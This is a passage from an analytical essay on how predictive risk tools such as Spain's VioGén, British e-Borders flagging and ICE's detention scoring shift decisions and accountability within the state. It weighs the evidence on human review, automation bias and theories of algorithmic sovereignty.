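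Asking staff to explain why they rejected a tool's recommendation is useful because their reasons can reveal faults in the rules, and having to write a reason makes it harder to override a recommendation out of prejudice, as some judges in Virginia may have done. Acceptances are worth explaining for the same reasons, since they can also rest on prejudice or inattention. If staff explain only their rejections, managers learn a lot about cases where the tool and the caseworker disagreed, but almost nothing about cases where both were wrong.

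Outsiders have had difficulty checking any of this. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) still calls IPIC "opaque" two years after the disclosure, and complains that officials redact documents and routinely cite national security when refusing requests.

### Who gets the blame

VioGén estimates the danger to women in Spain who report violence by a partner or former partner. The national police, the Guardia Civil and hundreds of local forces use it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. An officer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. The software multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds the results to give a risk level. Women at higher levels have received regular patrols near their homes,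 access to a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements, and women at lower levels have received less help, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) explains.

Officers can raise the computed level, but they reportedly keep it in about 95% of cases. The figure is well known from *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an audit that the Spanish research foundation Eticas began in 2021. Eticas had to reverse-engineer the system without access to it, because the ministry never took up its offer of a free internal audit. reframe[Tech], a German technology policy project, traces the 95% to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024, so it may have held for a decade, but both figures predate the overhaul of the system in January 2025.

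Eticas therefore concludes that an algorithm is making the decision. A high rate of agreement cannot prove this, since officers might usually reach the same level on their own, as the judge in Dane County often did. But the 95% agreement rate does limit how many errors the review can correct. If the computed level were wrong in 15% of cases and officers changed only 5%, at least 10% would remain wrong, even if every change corrected an error.

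An officer's incentives may discourage him from changing a woman's risk level. If he raises it and nothing happens to her, he has used up patrols that other women needed, and nobody will know whether the patrols prevented an attack. If he keeps a low level and the man attacks her, he can say that he followed the system. This is an inference from how the system works, and Spanish forces may well discipline officers for careless assessments. But an organisation that blames people mainly for departing from a score makes agreement the safe choice, even for someone who believes the score is wrong.

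In 2022, VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, in Madrid, as low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the result and she went home without further protection. Her husband was free the next day, after a night in custody. Seven weeks later, he stabbed her to death and killed himself. One case can't show that an officer working without the software would have recognised the danger, and The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. Ángeles Carmona, who chaired the Spanish judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, called it the best device available for protecting women's lives.

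In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants were not police officers, and no lives were at risk. Still, the result suggests that an agency should ask whether a reviewer's reasoning was sound and whether her decisions are usually right, and not only why she departed from the score.

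In October 2026, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms after finding that only 1% of active cases were rated at high or extreme risk, according to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026). That share may be too low, or it may be right, because murder is very rare even among men whom women have reported. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the interior ministry is preparing new risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders. Better risk factors would leave officers fewer mistakes to catch, but would not change their reasons for accepting a score they doubt.

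### Officers who ignore or outwit the score

Ethnographers, who spend long periods watching people at work, have recorded how police and court staff sometimes avoid following a computer's recommendations. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared a large urban police department with a criminal court in the United States. In both places, staff feared that the software would make their skills less valuable and help managers watch them. They responded by foot-dragging, or using the tools as little as they could, and by obscuring the data the tools relied on.

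*Algorithms in Practice* (Christin, 2017), a study of American courts and newsrooms, describes how some court staff gamed the software by adjusting the information they entered until it returned the score they thought right. Such overrides would not appear in any statistics, because the official record shows a person agreeing with the software.

Officers using VioGén could also influence the score through their answers to its questionnaire. The Basque police use a separate tool for domestic violence, and its questions leave room for interpretation. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that officers must decide whether a man is very jealous and whether he comes from a country with "a different culture to the western one". An officer can choose answers that raise the score out of worry for a woman or dislike of foreigners. Where the questions leave this much discretion, officers may be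 using a good deal of judgement, both careful and prejudiced, even if they rarely override the score.

Organisations can also unintentionally cause people to ignore a tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania about a new instrument for predicting reoffending, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss attributed this to organisational causes rather than personal distrust of computers: local customs about the reports judges receive before sentencing, changes officials had made to the instrument after years of public criticism, and poor communication with judges.

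Kearney and colleagues (2024), cited by Jorgensen and colleagues, interviewed 40 people working for Police Scotland. Officers were averse to predictive risk assessment and facial recognition and worried that reliance on data would erode community policing. They gave these opinions in interviews and might behave differently with a flag on the screen and a supervisor waiting.

Resistance can protect the public if the predictions are poor, but it is not review, because staff who fear surveillance by their managers have reasons to resist accurate tools as well as bad ones. An officer who ignores every forecast goes back to hunches that nobody records. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion into less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account. Managers who see staff resisting may make overrides harder, which would also discourage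 officers who have good reasons to override.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks governments should stop treating human review as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's output. He argues from experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system by promising that a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

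Security agencies give assurances of this kind, as DHS did to Congress in 2008 and the Home Office does about IPIC. EPIC warned the ICO about a related danger in comments on draft guidance for automated decisions. If the rules stop applying once a person is involved, an agency can avoid them by having someone press a button while the software makes every meaningful choice.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. A democratic body would then have to approve the plan in public before the agency could use the algorithm.

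People who think that review can work have evidence that reviewers can do the job. The West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice about aircraft, and a minority of the 62 judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Ditz and colleagues note that an organisation can improve oversight through software design, training, time for review and clear responsibilities. On this view, Lavender and IPIC show what happens to review under bad working conditions, and Green is wrong to treat poor reviewing as unavoidable.

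The two positions differ less than they seem to. Anyone who is confident that well-designed review works should be willing to test it before the system goes live, which is most of what Green asks for. His argument is strongest against agencies that promise review but never measure how well it works. It is a weaker argument for abandoning human review, because an agency without reviewers might act on the system's flags directly.

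Better working conditions for reviewers do not resolve disagreement about systems that some people reject in principle. Groups in the British workshop on police AI, for example, rejected risk assessment of individuals. An excellent reviewer would reduce the number of mistakes without answering that objection, and her presence could make the system easier to defend politically. Green's requirement to justify the use of an algorithm before designing its oversight does address the objection.

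### Designing a review that works

An agency can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the computer's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Recording a judgement first was one of three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice, and together the three reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least. The aircraft studies are the nearest test in security work, but every participant in them answered before receiving advice, so they can't show whether answering first made a difference.

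Border analysts normally receive a file because the computer has flagged it, so hiding the score helps only if their queue also contains unflagged cases.

Planted test cases have the best record in security work. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of guns or bombs into images of real bags, and the screener learns at once whether she noticed. This measures each screener's detection rate and keeps threat images from becoming too rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Newly trained airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare (Wolfe and colleagues, 2013).

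The correct conclusion to draw from a traveller's file is less clear than whether a picture shows a gun. To test reviewers, an agency could plant old cases whose outcomes it knows. It should include false flags as well as real threats, because otherwise a reviewer who approves every flag would score perfectly. The software would have to identify each planted case as a test before anyone acted on it.

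The Home Office could easily make accepting and rejecting an algorithm's recommendation take equal effort by asking for one sentence of explanation in either case. The evidence for this comes from outside security work, mainly from the experiment on correcting AI suggestions. People in a hurry will paste the same sentence into every file, so managers would need to read a sample of the explanations, including those for acceptances.

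The study by Angelova and colleagues shows that recording overrides has been useful in courts. Spain must already be recording overrides in some form, because nobody could have calculated the 95% figure otherwise. The Home Office checks a random sample of IPIC's data and rules every year and could extend the sample to its caseworkers' decisions. But if managers used such records to punish individual mistakes, staff would learn to avoid overrides, or to change the inputs as the court staff did.

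Limits on caseload have less direct evidence behind them. EU aviation rules say that airport screeners should not normally look at X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break. This protects their attention but doesn't limit how many bags they must clear in that time. A cap for analysts would have to be based on how long a proper check takes. If ten analysts each spend six hours a day reviewing and a file takes half an hour, they can review 120 files a day. If the system produces 400 flags a day, the agency has to raise the threshold, hire more analysts or leave 280 flags unread. The cap means little unless officers are also forbidden to act on unread flags.

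## Does the algorithm take over the sovereign decision?

Giving reviewers more time and fairer incentives makes sense if they make the decisions, but several security scholars doubt that they do. In their view, the people and software that select a case have made much of the decision before an officer opens the file. Part of the sovereign power, meaning the power to decide on exceptions to the law, has therefore moved to those people and that software.

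### Exceptions, norms and petty sovereigns

The idea of sovereignty as a decision comes from *Political Theology* (1922) by Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. The book opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Schmitt reasoned that no law can list every emergency in advance, so someone must judge that an emergency exists and suspend the ordinary rules to deal with it. In his view, whoever can do that holds supreme power, regardless of the constitution. A minister who suspends the right to a court hearing after a bombing makes such a decision, whereas a clerk who refuses a visa because a form is incomplete is applying a rule.

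The French philosopher Michel Foucault described a different kind of power in his lectures of 1978. To protect people from smallpox, a government can measure death rates by age and district, then use inoculation to bring the worst rates closer to the average. It works with measured norms and accepts that some cases will still occur. Amoore (2011) stresses in *Data derivatives* that Foucault did not think this way of governing had replaced older powers. A border agency can therefore rank millions of travellers by risk and still detain one of them because an official decides to.

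Judith Butler, an American philosopher, brought the two ideas together in *Precarious Life* (2004), which discusses the US detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. Officials could hold a prisoner there indefinitely, without trial, by deeming him dangerous. Butler called such officials "petty sovereigns", meaning bureaucrats who held exceptional power over individual lives without clear authority for it.

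A border guard who detains a traveller on suspicion exercises a power somewhat like a sovereign's. The dispute is about what happens to that power when the suspicion is based on a computer's prediction.

### How a guard's decision moves into a calculation

Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, makes a four-step argument that draws on interviews with people who designed and ran e-Borders, a British programme that scored people entering and leaving the country.

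1. After the attacks of 2001, governments wanted to stop attackers whom nobody had yet identified. They began to act on possible futures, whether or not the feared event would ever have happened.
2. Nobody can look up an unknown attacker on a list, so rules that join scattered details select whom officers see. One imagined rule flags a traveller who has visited Pakistan, stayed for more than three months and let someone else pay for the flight.
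3. An "offline team" works out these rules in advance. The guard's decision about whom to stop, question or detain moves into the rules, and the guard reads the answer off a screen.
4. Part of the authority to decide therefore lies in the calculation and in the many small judgements that went into it.

Amoore calls the resulting flag a "data derivative", after the financial product. A trader can profit from a derivative based on thousands of mortgages without owning a house or knowing any of the borrowers. A flag can likewise move between screens without the booking details behind it. She concludes that privacy rules are ineffective when they only limit which data agencies collect and keep, because an agency can draw its inference and then delete the data. Her argument is convincing for limits on storage but less so for limits on collection. A flagging rule that depends on in-flight meals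 cannot work if the meal choices are removed first, as Canada's privacy commissioner required.

The interviews show how officers' intuitions became rules. A customs officer reading records of sea journeys could tell that a man who had passed through several ports and paid cash was probably a sailor going home at the end of a contract. The programme's deputy director told Amoore that the aim was to "automate that kind of intuition". Software designers, police, and officers from immigration, customs and counter-terrorism asked one another questions such as what age range a rule about drug couriers should cover.

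What counted as normal also kept changing. The smallpox statistics Foucault described gave officials a fairly steady norm for each group, but the deputy director said that an anomaly was self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time". One rule flagged one-way tickets that a third party had bought less than five days before travel. Insurers were buying such tickets to fly injured skiers home, so the flags clustered around ski routes, and the designers added flight routes to the rule.

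This episode suggests that the designers saw the false flags as mistakes and corrected them. Amoore reads it, less convincingly, as proof that false flags can never count as errors in such a system, since each one helps to refine the next rule. She is right, though, that the correction helped only later travellers, not the skiers whom the system had already flagged.

Amoore's weakest claim is that guards read their decisions off a screen. Her evidence comes from designers, consultants and managers, who were describing the response they wanted. One consultant said that the analysis "must be fed back in a decisive format" to border staff. People who sell or run a system may well overestimate how obediently staff use it, as the example of American court staff gaming their software suggests. Amoore's argument is stronger for automated gates, which can open or stay shut according to a score with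 no guard present.

The conclusion also depends partly on how we define a decision. Amoore follows the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that someone who merely applies a rule has not made a decision. By that definition, a guard who follows an algorithm's flag makes no decision, but neither did a guard in 1980 who followed a printed manual. So we can't conclude from this definition that algorithms have taken decisions away from guards.

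Amoore calls the guard's choices "sovereign decisions", but a guard who picks a passenger to question is normally using discretion within the law, not suspending it as Schmitt's sovereign does. If the guard never held that sovereign power, software could not have taken it over. Her argument is stronger as an account of where discretion has moved.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Amoore and Raley extend the argument to learned models. They think an analyst cannot meaningfully access how such a model selects cases. They also object to treating the "human in the loop", the person who must approve a system's output, as solely responsible. Other people chose the training data, set the threshold and decided how to verify the model, so the person who approves the output is only one of many who shaped it.

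Amoore and Raley also distrust the ideal behind the phrase. Drawing on the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, they say that the ideal of a free individual who weighs evidence and chooses only ever described people with enough wealth, leisure and power to live that way. People who thought of themselves like this also ordered much of the violence in international politics. On this view, returning the decision to a human does not by itself make it a good one.

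Ben Green opposes relying on human oversight for a different reason. He argues from experiments that people do it badly. Training that made reviewers much better would weaken his argument but not Amoore and Raley's, because even an excellent reviewer sees only the cases that others have selected.

Amoore and Raley's claim about access is less clear, because they also write that algorithmic systems "are in fact not inscrutable" and that researchers can examine the methods of calculation behind them. Both statements can be true if a researcher with the code and several months can find out what an analyst with a full queue cannot. In that case, much of the obstacle is a lack of time, training and permission, which an agency could change. For example, the agents who asked for Alek Schott to be stopped could have told the deputy why they were interested in the truck.

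### Anomalies instead of enemies

Schmitt also held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, meaning a public enemy rather than a personal one. Aradau and Blanke argued in 2017 that algorithms produce anomalies rather than enemies, and developed the argument in *Algorithmic Reason* (2022). Anomaly detection measures how far a person's records are from other people's, so people differ by degree and nobody starts out as a friend or an enemy.

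Aradau and Blanke draw on Georges Canguilhem, a French historian of medicine, to explain the difference between "anomaly" and "abnormal". "Anomaly" comes from a Greek word for uneven ground. An anomaly in the body may be harmless, or even an improvement, whereas calling something abnormal implies that it should be different.

The NSA's slides on Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, listed his employer next to his supposed membership of al-Qaeda. An investigator deciding whether Zaidan was an enemy would have to ask whether his job explained his contacts and travel. Measuring how unusual his pattern was cannot answer that question, because the pattern is just as unusual whatever the reason for it.

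An agency still has to turn these degrees of similarity into a decision to stop a traveller or let them through. Older ideas about enemies also affect which people an agency measures. After the London bombings of July 2005, Prime Minister Tony Blair asked for the e-Borders trial to cover flights between Pakistan and London. According to Amoore, this added a new person of interest to the rules, "the British citizen of Pakistani origin". Identifying this familiar kind of suspect group did not require anomaly detection.

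Aradau and Blanke think such prejudice persists. They borrow the term "nanoracism" from the philosopher Achille Mbembe to describe how racism can work through tiny details, such as phone use and overnight stays in Zaidan's case. Their evidence suggests that anomaly detection has changed how agencies find suspects more than whom governments fear.

Aradau and Blanke also doubt that Schmitt is the right guide to algorithmic decisions. To see where such decisions occur, they used public data from Chicago to work through the crime-forecasting code that CivicScape had published. Each step, such as choosing what to include, seemed minor but limited what they could do next. It became "less and less clear what we had decided" and what the software had produced.

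Aradau and Blanke compare this with the philosopher Günther Anders's reflections on the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders thought it inaccurate to say that the airman who released the bomb had "acted", since he made a tiny movement and never saw the people the bomb killed. In Anders's view, modern work lets people cause effects they cannot imagine. Aradau and Blanke conclude that algorithmic decisions are closer to an administrator's everyday discretion than to Schmitt's exceptional act.

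This account describes routine screening better than the idea of a sovereign decision does. The evidence for it is limited. It comes from two researchers who worked with a company's code but without its data, and a police force would divide the work differently. The account also applies less well to choices such as Blair's, which one identifiable person made for a stated purpose.

### Pre-emption and the freedom to imagine

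In Amoore's account, the officer at the border has less to decide. Stockdale (2011), in *Thinking Through Pre-emptive Security*, argues that whoever makes the sovereign decision has gained freedom. Pre-emption means acting against a threat that may not exist yet. It is justified by how terrible the imagined event would be, rather than how likely it is, so evidence does little to constrain the decision. *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*, an E-International Relations essay on the same theme, describes uncertainty as the reason for acting.

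Stockdale's main example is the invasion of Iraq. Officials in the Bush administration warned that the "smoking gun", the proof that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, might come as a mushroom cloud, which made waiting for proof look reckless. In July 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, because they believed he was about to carry out a suicide attack. Stockdale blames the shooting on pre-emption, which shortens the time for thought. Officers who expected an explosion at any moment did not stop to check.

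Neither example depends on an algorithm. Both show an attitude to risk that prediction software did not create but may support. The software could strengthen this attitude by making a suspicion look like a finding. It could also weaken the attitude, because officials who receive a computed estimate have to consider how likely the event is. Stockdale does not compare the two possibilities.

Amoore and Stockdale disagree less than they appear to, because they are writing about different people. A minister who orders screening to prevent an imagined attack gains discretion, while the guard who does the screening may lose some. Blair's request had both effects if the guards followed the resulting flags.

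### Algorithmic states of exception

In *Algorithmic States of Exception*, McQuillan (2015) makes the boldest claim about law, arguing that predictions increasingly have the force of law without being law. He draws on the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who considered actions with this force the mark of a "state of exception", a situation such as martial law in which a government suspends ordinary law and rights. McQuillan argues that instead of one declared emergency, people face "continuous partial states of exception", in which they meet a series of separate penalties and exclusions.

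One of his examples is the US no-fly list. People usually discover they are on it when they try to board a plane, and the only way to find out whether they have been removed is to try again. Another is Chicago's "heat list". A police commander visited people on it to warn them, and at least one man feared his neighbours would take him for an informer. Officials pointed to the mathematics when critics accused the police of discriminating against Black residents.

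Some of these examples fit better than others. The no-fly list comes closest to a suspension of ordinary protections, but a government office compiles it, and an airline can check a name against it without predicting anything. McQuillan also includes Facebook's closure of users' accounts, although a company that enforces its own terms of service does not suspend any law. If "state of exception" covers all of these cases, it loses much of the meaning Agamben gave it, in which the state itself sets the law aside.

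McQuillan accepts that privacy and data protection rules may be useful as a tactic but calls them "futile as a strategy". He argues that predictive algorithms obscure how they reach an inference, so nobody can give the reasoning the open examination that due process requires. He also argues that in a state of exception the legal distinction between public and private no longer applies, so a right to privacy has nothing to protect.

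Events have not supported this as a general claim. Congress stopped Total Information Awareness, the EU's highest court allowed passenger screening only with proper human checks, and a Texas jury found a county liable for a stop that began with a federal tip. Legal limits can work when a court or legislature learns enough to apply them. Governments can sometimes keep them from learning it, as two journalists found.

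### Two journalists and the kill list

In March 2017, Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, sued the Trump administration, alleging that the United States had wrongly put them on its "kill list" of people to attack with drones. Aradau and Blanke follow the case through the court papers. Zaidan relied on the leaked NSA slides about SKYNET. The government replied that even if SKYNET had labelled him a potential terrorist, officials had not necessarily approved killing him, because they could also respond with financial sanctions or a flight ban. Judge Rosemary Collyer found no adequate link between SKYNET and the kill list and dismissed his claim.

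The judge allowed Kareem's claim to continue because he was a US citizen who said he had narrowly survived five strikes in Syria. In September 2019 she dismissed it too, after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, had argued that a person who knew he was a target could change his behaviour to escape. An appeals court later ruled that Kareem's claim was not plausible because many armed forces were fighting in the same parts of Syria.

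No court established that either man was on the list. The government's defence relied on the distinction between a flag and a decision to act on it, which Amoore's argument blurs. Officials may well make a separate decision before any strike, but outsiders cannot check this.

The public record shows that officials put Kareem's case beyond challenge by invoking a legal privilege, which a judge accepted. If anything in the case resembles Schmitt's exception, it is this act, not SKYNET's calculation. Agamben's idea of a space that is outside the law yet belongs to it also fits the privilege better than it fits a closed Facebook account.

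### Human thresholds, old hunches and new excuses

One objection to these theories is that people still choose the algorithm's thresholds and uses. Blair chose the flight routes, and officials choose whether a flag leads to questioning or a missile strike. The theorists largely concede this, since Amoore and Raley list many such choices themselves. They can reply that people make these choices early, in different offices, and without seeing the person affected. For example, nobody on the e-Borders team decided to flag a particular injured skier.

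This reply refutes the idea that the officer at the desk makes the whole decision, and the chain of decisions in the Border Patrol's programme is evidence for it. The reply does not show that machines have replaced people. Nobody writes the rules of a learned model, however, so a flag may now depend partly on something that no person intended or noticed.

A historical objection is that officials used opaque hunches and secret lists long before they had algorithms. The customs officer who recognised sailors on their way home probably could not have explained everything he relied on, and a traveller he stopped could not inspect his reasoning, just as travellers cannot inspect a neural network's. A written version of his intuition would at least be easier to test.

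Amoore answers that turning intuitions into software also conceals them. A traveller may recognise prejudice in an officer's questions, but the same prejudice looks like a technical result when it reaches another officer as a score. Opacity is not new, but software can widen its effects. One officer's bad hunch affects the people in his queue, whereas a bad rule affects everyone who fits it, at every port that uses the system. A shared rule also repeats the same mistake, while officers with different hunches would make different ones.

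The most practically important objection is that spreading a decision across people and machines may excuse the people in charge. If people and machines made the decision together, a minister can say that no one in particular made it. Amoore and Raley ask who takes responsibility for errors but do not name anyone. Amoore adds that she is not proposing "some form of humanist project of proper ethical judgement", a position that might help a negligent official avoid blame.

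Their defenders can reply that the theory makes more people responsible. It draws attention to the designer who chose the training data and the manager who set the threshold, and Amoore wants critics to uncover these hidden judgements. But spreading responsibility among more people can leave each of them with less of the blame.

The solution is to distinguish the people who cause a decision from those who must answer for it. A hospital can answer for an operation that a dozen staff helped to get wrong, even if no one person caused the whole failure. Even if a decision comes about as Amoore and Raley describe, a legislature can name in advance an official who must answer for it.

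### Which claims could be checked?

Some of these claims are about facts, and evidence could count against them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Guards read their decisions off the flag | Guards often release flagged travellers because of other evidence |
| Analysts cannot find out why a case surfaced | Analysts can correctly say which changes to a record would remove its flag |
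| What counts as normal keeps changing | An agency's logs show the same rules running unchanged for months |
| Pre-emption frees officials from evidence | Officials refuse to act on terrible but unlikely scenarios |

The Dane County trial is the closest test of the claim about guards, and the judge in that trial often departed from the algorithm's recommendation. But a judge at a hearing has more time and authority than a guard at a passport desk, so a border agency would have to run its own trial to find out how its guards respond.

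An agency could test the claim about analysts quite cheaply by showing them a flagged booking, asking whether the flag would disappear if the traveller had paid by card, and then running the altered booking through the software. Analysts who can read the rules should do well. If analysts using a learned model did no better than chance, even with time and training, that would strongly support Amoore and Raley. The results would probably differ between systems, in which case a general claim about "the analyst" would be too broad.

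Other claims are ways of describing the practice. Two people could agree on every fact about a border stop and still disagree about whether the software exercised authority or was a tool that people used. No experiment could settle that, but one description can still be more useful than another. Amoore's description led her to the people who wrote the rules, whom she would have missed if she had studied only the guard.

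Calling a practice a state of exception can also mislead people about the remedy, because it suggests that someone has suspended the law and ought to restore it. Often the ordinary law already allows the practice. A "whisper" stop for a real traffic offence, for example, suspends no law, so opponents of such stops would have to change the law.

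## How do predictive systems shift authority inside the state?

Most predictive systems leave the law in force but change which officials decide how to apply it. Some officials set the criteria for a score, some can override it, and some can inspect how it was produced. These powers are easier to trace than sovereignty as philosophers define it. In US immigration detention, for example, researchers have obtained the scoring rules and a court has examined the results.

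### How ICE scored people for detention

By January 2013, ICE was using the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) across the country to recommend whether to detain people while the government tried to deport them. Officials promised the tool would tie detention to the risk that a person would abscond or endanger the public. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed its rules from more than 1,700 pages of records they obtained by suing. DHS had at first said it had no such records.

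The RCA was a points table written by officials rather than a model learned from data. An officer recorded vulnerabilities such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checked whether the law made detention mandatory. It then added up points for criminal history. In 2013, an ordinary traffic offence scored two points. A drink-driving or domestic violence charge that had brought someone to ICE's attention scored seven even without a conviction, the same as murder.

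A separate total estimated the risk of flight. Having no stable address added two points, living with close family subtracted one, and having a spouse or child with US citizenship subtracted two. The software converted each total into a rating of low, medium or high and looked up the combination in a table. It could recommend release, detention with a bond (a deposit the person could pay to leave) or detention without one, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to explain any departure from a recommendation.

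Soon after its national launch, the tool recommended releasing only 0.8% of people and detaining 47% without bond. Supervisors released 10% and detained 76% without bond. More than nine in ten of the people they released were therefore people the tool had not recommended releasing.

### Changing policy by changing the points

In February 2013 ICE supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations, often because of local custom. Some offices automatically detained anyone with a drink-driving offence, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE headquarters changed the tool's points and thresholds in January 2014, partly to reduce the need for overrides, so the officers' habits were now shaping the central rules. Evans and Koulish found no sign that headquarters had checked whether people with low scores had gone on to abscond or commit crimes.

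In February 2015 ICE headquarters rewrote the flight-risk score to match the Obama administration's priorities for deportation. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now scored 14 points, enough alone for a high rating, and a history of absconding no longer counted. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the tool's recommendation to release.

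Suppose a man entered the country without permission in 2005. He has lived with his family at the same address for years, and he has a lawyer and a daughter who is a US citizen. ICE encounters him because of a traffic charge, and he has one traffic conviction from two years earlier. Evans and Koulish's tables give these results:

| | 2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 | From June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
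| Public safety points | 4 (low) | 4 (medium) | 0 (low) | Not published |
| Flight points | −5 (low) | −10 (low) | −3 (low) | Not published |
| Recommendation | Release | Supervisor decides | Release | Detain, or supervisor decides |

The man's circumstances are the same in every column. In 2014, headquarters lowered the highest score that counted as a low risk from four to three. In 2015, it stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, which helped people who could not get a driving licence because of their immigration status. After June 2017, no set of facts could produce a recommendation to release him.

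These changes also affected which decisions supervisors had to justify. In 2013 a supervisor who wanted to detain this man would have had to explain why. In 2014 the supervisor could detain him without explanation, because the tool had made no recommendation to depart from. Once the tool recommended detention, supervisors had to justify only decisions to release.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measured the effect of the 2017 change to ICE's risk assessment tool by comparing decisions just before and just after it, a period in which the people ICE arrested probably changed little. The share released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers were only slightly more likely to override it. When officers did choose release, supervisors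 became more likely to overrule them.

This is strong evidence that the new software changed what officers did, but it does not show why they followed it. They may have trusted the score or understood the change as an instruction from their superiors. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence mattered, since ICE officers answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not. ICE also changed the flight-risk points on the same day, and the study could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing the release recommendation.

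According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, DHS said it had changed the tool to fit an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release". President Trump signed the order early in 2017, but Reuters did not reveal the software change until June 2018. For a year, people in detention and their lawyers could read the order without knowing that ICE had built it into a tool that was supposed to assess each person.

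### What a court could find out, and what it could change

In February 2020 two men whom ICE had detained without bond sued on behalf of others in the same position. They alleged that ICE's New York office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein's opinion in the case, *Velesaca v. Wolf*, relies heavily on the agency's own data, which Hausman had analysed for the plaintiffs. Before the 2017 change, the office detained without bond 465 (53%) of the 874 people whom the RCA rated low on both risks. Afterwards it detained 310 (96%) of 322 such people without bond.

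ICE replied that no such policy existed and that the tool left the decision "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". It said that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in 2019 had convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein answered that this could explain a sudden fall in releases only if the people ICE arrested had also changed around 2017, but the evidence showed ICE arresting more people without a criminal background. He ordered the office to stop applying stricter release practices than it had used before the change.

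The software probably caused only part of the fall in New York. Across all risk levels, the share of people the office released or offered bond fell from about 29% to about 2%, a much steeper drop than Hausman found nationally. The figures are not directly comparable, because New York's are averages over several years and Hausman measured a sudden change. Still, the difference fits the plaintiffs' claim that local managers went further than the new software required.

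The plaintiffs' lawyers said in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* that ICE had kept using the altered tool after the order. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that the two sides settled that year, with ICE still denying that it had ever had a no-release policy. From March 2022 to February 2025, the New York office released people in only 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. A judge cited these figures in finding that the office had not complied with the settlement, according to Newsday. The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case, said in *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that the court had ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan and added a day of monitoring for every day of further non-compliance.

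Headquarters changed detention decisions across the country with a single update. Plaintiffs challenged the change at one office and won, but five years of litigation did not reverse it there in practice.

### The Hurricane Score

ICE used a model called the Hurricane Score to estimate how likely someone under supervision in the community was to abscond. The agency's engineers trained it on closed cases. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, officers could consider the score when they reviewed how closely to supervise someone and which monitoring technology to use. The inventory lists sex and age among the model's variables. DHS offered no appeal against a score, saying that law, operational limits or government guidance ruled one out. The department's chief AI officer carried out the review described as independent.

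The model also used a person's existing level of monitoring as an input. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, warns that this could create a loop in which close supervision raises a person's score and the higher score justifies closer supervision. But the level of monitoring may also have been a useful predictor if officers had good reasons for watching some people more closely. To separate these effects, ICE would have to compare similar people under different levels of supervision, and it has published no such comparison.

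Tech Policy Press reports that DHS kept both the Hurricane Score and the RCA when it shut down several other AI programs by the end of 2024. ICE had retired the score by July 2026. A researcher interviewed by FedScoop could only guess that it had not helped ICE as intended. Retiring the model prevents new scores, but does not by itself change the supervision levels officers had already chosen with its help.

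### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

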